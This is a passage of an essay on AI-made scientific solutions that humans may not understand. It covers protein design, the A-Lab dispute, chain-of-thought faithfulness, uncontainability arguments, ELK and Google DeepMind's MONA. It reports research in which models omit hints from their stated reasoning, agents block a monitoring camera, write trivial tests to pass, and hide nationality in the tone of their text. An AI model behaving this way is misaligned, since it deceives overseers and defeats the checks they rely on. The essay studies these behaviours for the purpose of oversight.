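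Three of the IL-7Rα designs bound to their target, but that doesn't show that GPT-6.2's plan was right, because a minibinder can bind at a different place or angle than planned. Researchers could check by determining the structure of the two proteins bound together and seeing whether they touch where the plan specified. They could also have GPT-6.2 predict which designs will bind before testing them. Even if the plan passed both checks, the specialised models would account for some of the success, because they chose the amino acids and removed the worst candidates without giving reasons.

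OpenAI's models needed that help. When they predicted a protein's complete structure from its amino acids alone, the best of them averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. A model that predicts folding this poorly can still plan a good shape, but its explanation of why a particular sequence will work is less trustworthy.

GPT-6.2 did better in some tests where it started from an existing minibinder and wrote a new sequence for it. For the target MDM2, 75 of 88 new sequences bound, and for VEGF-A, 26 of 42 did. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives a much weaker result for PD-1, where 8 of 59 bound. It also notes that the tests measured only binding. It is still unknown whether the proteins are stable, avoid sticking to other molecules or have any useful effect in the body.

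### The A-Lab and its new compounds

A protein designed from scratch is almost certain to be new. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 60 has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences. It is much harder to show that a solid made from a few elements is new, because chemists have been mixing and heating elements for centuries.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The lab tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products and revised failed recipes. In 17 days the A-Lab reportedly made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted.

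The A-Lab's software identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. It found that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had often ignored disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal.

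Suppose a calculation predicts a new compound in which metals A and B alternate in neat layers. In the furnace, A and B may instead occupy the same positions at random, forming a material that chemists may have known for decades. Both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and the X-ray pattern of the ordered one may differ only by a few faint extra peaks. Software that checks for the ordered compound can easily report a success when those peaks are missing.

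Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The robots had made real materials with little help, so the demonstration has some value even if the critics are right. But specialists needed to examine each X-ray pattern to check the claim of discovery, and they did so only after publication.

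### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

When a language model explains why it made a choice, the explanation may be factually wrong, as GPT-5's would be if spermidine had no effect on yield. The explanation may also misstate what led the model to the choice.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested for the second kind of error. The researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did in 39 percent. In the other cases, the models gave reasons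 for the new answer without mentioning the hint.

Newer models such as GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 may do better or worse. A laboratory experiment is also a less clear test, because nobody plants the cause of the model's choice of ingredient. GPT-5 could have added spermidine because many published recipes contain it, and then written the textbook explanation of what it does. Readers of its notebook could not tell whether that explanation was its actual reason.

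This may not matter much to someone who wants to understand the recipe. GPT-5's explanation could be wrong about why it picked spermidine but still right about why spermidine works, and researchers can test the chemistry without knowing how the network made its choice. Explaining a policy is different from explaining a solution. Written reasons are most useful here as hypotheses. Physicists took months to find the principle behind one of Urania's detectors, while GPT-5 offered several candidate principles as soon as the researchers asked.

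Knowing how a model actually reached its answer matters more when people use its stated reasons to decide what to trust without running a test. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* predicts what a protein does and writes out its reasoning. Experiments have established the function of fewer than 0.1 percent of the more than 250 million protein sequences in the UniProt database, so biologists have to accept most predictions unchecked. Written reasoning helps them if it exposes a weak argument. But if a model reaches its answer in some other way and then writes a convincing argument for it, biologists may trust a wrong prediction more than they would have without the argument.

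GPT-5's explanations are much easier to check. One plate holds 78 recipes, so the robots could test the claims about buffer and spermidine on the same plate in about a day, by taking the best recipe and changing one ingredient at a time.

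## Could some physical solutions stay beyond human understanding?

Biologists can test GPT-5's explanations using chemistry they already know. A more capable system might find a solution that depends on facts nobody has discovered, or one whose explanation is too long for anyone to read. Writers on AI disagree about how likely this is, which matters when people must decide whether to let a machine carry out a plan they do not understand.

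### An air conditioner in the 11th century

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) contrasts small games with the physical world. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but knows that it won't knock over the board. In the physical world, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. Even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer, and Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes the game by using its transistors as a radio. The evolved radio makes this slightly more plausible, although that circuit could only receive signals.

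Yudkowsky then imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it enough to cool the room. Someone who saw only a sketch of the machine and did not know that pressure affects temperature would have no reason to expect cold air from it. Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it can win with options that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance.

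A LessWrong entry on the same idea, *strong uncontainability*, argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century technology, even though they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th. It also questions whether the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this thinking to a conflict between people and a much smarter AI. They expect people to lose but think nobody can predict exactly how, partly because the AI would understand the world's rules better.

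The best reply is that people know some of the rules very well. The LessWrong entry gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemists know why this fails, and no amount of intelligence should make it work. The entry also mentions faster-than-light travel. If that were possible, it would be harder to explain why nobody from another star has arrived.

This reply answers the argument from undiscovered laws of nature, but a solution can also depend on an undocumented fact about a particular material or machine. Thompson's tone discriminator needed no new physics, but an engineer who trusted a simulation of it would have rejected a working design. People can also know all the rules without knowing what follows from them, as when professional Go players thought move 37 was a mistake even though the game's rules fit on a page.

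The air conditioner example shows that people may fail to recognise a solution in advance, but they might still understand it later. A patient teacher could explain an air conditioner to an 11th-century blacksmith, starting from the fact that a bicycle pump gets warm when someone uses it. The LessWrong entry treats later understanding as a separate question, and leaves open whether a superintelligent machine could do things that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, "as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner".

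### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could ever be in the chimpanzee's position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. His argument draws on the theory of computation. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so another mind could be faster or remember more but could not understand anything that people never could. People can make up for slow thinking and poor memory with paper and computers. He argues that insisting something would still be beyond them amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

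One obstacle to human understanding is the length of an explanation. The LessWrong entry says that a person with enough paper could carry out, step by step, the computations of a mind that understands something, but that this would explain it to the person only in a "trivial sense." A person can follow the steps without knowing what they are about.

Suppose the right setting for a machine depends on 20 switches, and no pattern connects the switches to the setting. A full account is a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. An engineer who read one row per second for eight hours a day would finish in about 36 days, but would still have to look up every new case. Deutsch can reply that such a table isn't an explanation, so his claim doesn't cover it. But then his claim doesn't guarantee that a useful machine will have an explanation in his sense, let alone a short one.

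Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, connects the unpredictability of AI with two ideas about programs. Under Rice's theorem, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Neither idea settles whether people can understand a particular invention. People can still prove a great deal about an individual program despite Rice's theorem. If a useful device were irreducible, a simulation would be the shortest account of what it does, but nobody has shown that any of the strange chips or detectors is irreducible.

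A long search can also produce a result that has a short explanation. Melvin's search for entangled states produced a surprising design, and physicists later worked out the pencil-and-paper rule behind it. Nobody could have inferred from the length of the search that such a rule existed.

The other problem is that some solutions rest on judgement that people can't put into words. KataGo's main developer thinks this is true of move 37. Deutsch's supporters could answer that players have learned to use such moves anyway, and that the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved without anyone naming the concepts for them. This is a good answer for board games, where a student can study thousands of positions and find out within seconds whether each choice was right. Someone learning to judge a fusion reactor's commands would get far fewer examples, and a bad guess could break the machine.

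Deutsch may therefore be right in principle, but that may not help an engineer who has to decide within days. How far ahead of people a machine can get also matters, and this depends partly on how much it can learn without waiting for results from the physical world.

### Waiting for experiments

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that experiments limit what AI can learn. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they contrast AlphaZero, which surpassed people at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken more than two decades to develop. Like AlphaZero, the cars improved through a repeated loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand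 the driving only a little each round.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect stricter limits when AI has to go beyond existing human knowledge. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy will probably require experiments on people or organisations, and societies will not, and should not, allow a rapid increase in such experiments. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where extra computation lets a machine far outperform people.

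If they are right, a machine will usually reach a strange solution through a long series of trials that people pay for and can study, which makes a sudden leap past human understanding less likely. Their argument is strongest for drugs and public policy, because the limits they describe come from the harm experiments can do to society. It is weaker for antennas and radio chips, which can be ruined in tests without much harm.

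*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a response in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that fast thinking has diminishing returns. It compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

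It then lists ways to shorten the hour in the shop. A clever experimenter may realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. They can also run many poor tests at the same time. For example, if a quick test answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, the majority of 15 such tests is right about 95 percent of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. Fifteen tests of Thompson's circuit on the same chip in the same warm room would all have missed its sensitivity to cold.

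The supplement's historical examples support a weaker conclusion than they are meant to. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years, which shows that researchers can speed up slow work, but it still took 13 years. Einstein's general theory of relativity matched Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919, so a careful thinker could have accepted it sooner. But astronomers had spent many decades collecting the observations of Mercury, and Einstein could not have replaced them by thinking harder.

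AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the driving example by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. Its authors think self-driving cars have progressed slowly because current AI needs so much data, and they see no reason why future systems couldn't learn from less data than people need. Teenagers have also spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move, so their hours at the wheel understate the data they learn from. But their example still shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take 20 years of driving.

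Simulation is only a partial answer, especially for anyone who accepts the argument about the air conditioner. If a solution depends on a fact that nobody knows, an AI must first learn that fact from existing or new observations. Scientific American makes a similar point about dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Logic alone cannot reveal what dark matter is, so an AI would need readings from a physical detector that people have to maintain.

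Automated laboratories help more because they provide new observations. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that scientists often need 10 to 100 times as many experiments as people can carry out, and that some areas of physics and biology may be too difficult for people to advance by themselves. GPT-5's six rounds of protein recipes took six months, but a reaction usually ran for only 20 hours, so a better-organised laboratory could probably go much faster. Better organisation would save less time on a clinical trial or a month-long wear test on a robot, because the test itself is slow.

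Faster laboratories could also produce working results more quickly than people can explain them. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a perspective article in *Nature*, warns of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". Many solutions would then stay unexplained because nobody had time to look for an explanation, even if each had a short one.

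### The diamond in the vault

People who cannot follow a plan may still hope to judge it by its predicted results. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how this can fail. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate. The AI's predictor takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

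Some of the action sequences, such as closing a door, are simple enough to understand, but many are not. The AI might find a long sequence after which the camera still shows the diamond on its pedestal. The sequence might have stopped a thief, swapped the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the camera, and the person watching would see the same video in each case.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might make all of them give false readings, and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. People could also refuse to use systems that choose plans they can't understand, but if such systems work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them.

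Their preferred approach is to get the predictor to report what it has inferred. To predict the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand how the plan works.

The difficulty is training the AI to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues suppose that engineers add a "reporter", a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations, and train it on simple cases where people know the right answers. The reporter could learn either to translate the information in those calculations into human terms or to give the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Both methods produce the same answers in simple cases, so the training cannot distinguish them. When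 a plan fools the person watching, the first kind of reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the second answers that it is safe.

Human mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get ten wrong because a trick fooled them. A reporter that describes the real situation matches 990 of the labels, while one that imitates human beliefs can match all 1,000, so training on these labels would favour the imitator. Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes looking for cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear on camera for a different reason than usual, so that people can treat those cases as suspicious.

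Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they did not need to show that the imitator is likely. Their thought experiment also assumes that the AI has information about what has gone wrong. Asking the AI can reveal information that people lack, but not if the AI lacks it too. When the Lausanne controller misused the reactor's coils, the simulator had never calculated the strain on the reactor, so even a perfectly honest reporter with access to the simulator could not have warned anyone.

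### Rewarding steps that an overseer can judge

Another approach is to train an agent so that it has no incentive to learn plans that people can't follow. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) start from a problem with using move 37 as a model for other tasks. The score in Go is exact, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the score may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score could be a good idea that people missed or could exploit a mistake in the score, and people may not be able to tell which.

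In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses each step to maximise

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The agent can therefore learn to take a step that looks pointless now because it leads to a large reward later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces all the later rewards with a judgement by an overseer:

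reward now + approval

The overseer must base its approval on how useful it expects the step to be later, without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from the results.

One of the paper's three experiments used a small grid world. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. Pushing in one box as intended in 5 steps would earn about 0.95, while blocking the camera with one box and then getting both into the hole in 20 steps would earn about 1.8. An ordinary agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera earned it no approval and the later points didn't count. Even inaccurate approval could produce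 good behaviour, though the agent then sometimes had to look more than one step ahead.

The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. For example, if every test of an adding program has the answer 0, a program that always prints 0 will pass. The model scored high in training but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on those better tests.

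In the last experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with more doubt. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

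The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinary model may have learned the code to avoid the penalty. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before the training began.

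The researchers also tried basing the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and rewarded the first step according to how well the decision turned out. The hidden code came back because it helped the copy decide. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer. This protects against tricks, but it also means the overseer rejects good ideas they don't understand.

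Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, writing that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. The professionals who took the move for a mistake would not have approved it in advance. AlphaGo's advantage came from many small judgements over the whole game, so an agent that needed human approval for each one would lose much of that advantage, even if losing move 37 alone might have mattered little.

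A better overseer could reduce this drawback. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people could consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a step will turn out. For Go, they could use KataGo, which would approve move 37, but they would have to trust its evaluations without being able to follow them. Prediction markets have a similar weakness, because traders who noticed the hidden code in the loan summaries might correctly bet that the model would score well, and the overseer would then reward the code.

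MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. The agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. That is hard for a reactor controller that sends thousands of commands a second. Physicists could not approve each command, so they would have to approve a longer manoeuvre or train another network to give approval on their behalf.

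A radio chip raises a different difficulty because the search proposes a finished layout and receives a score for it in one step, so MONA would neither prevent a strange design nor help anyone check it. Engineers can instead build the chip and measure it. They can accept a layout they don't understand if the measurements cover the conditions in which it will work and a failure does little harm, as is usually the case with a prototype chip. The Lausanne physicists had to be more careful, because each test of a strange method put their only reactor at risk.
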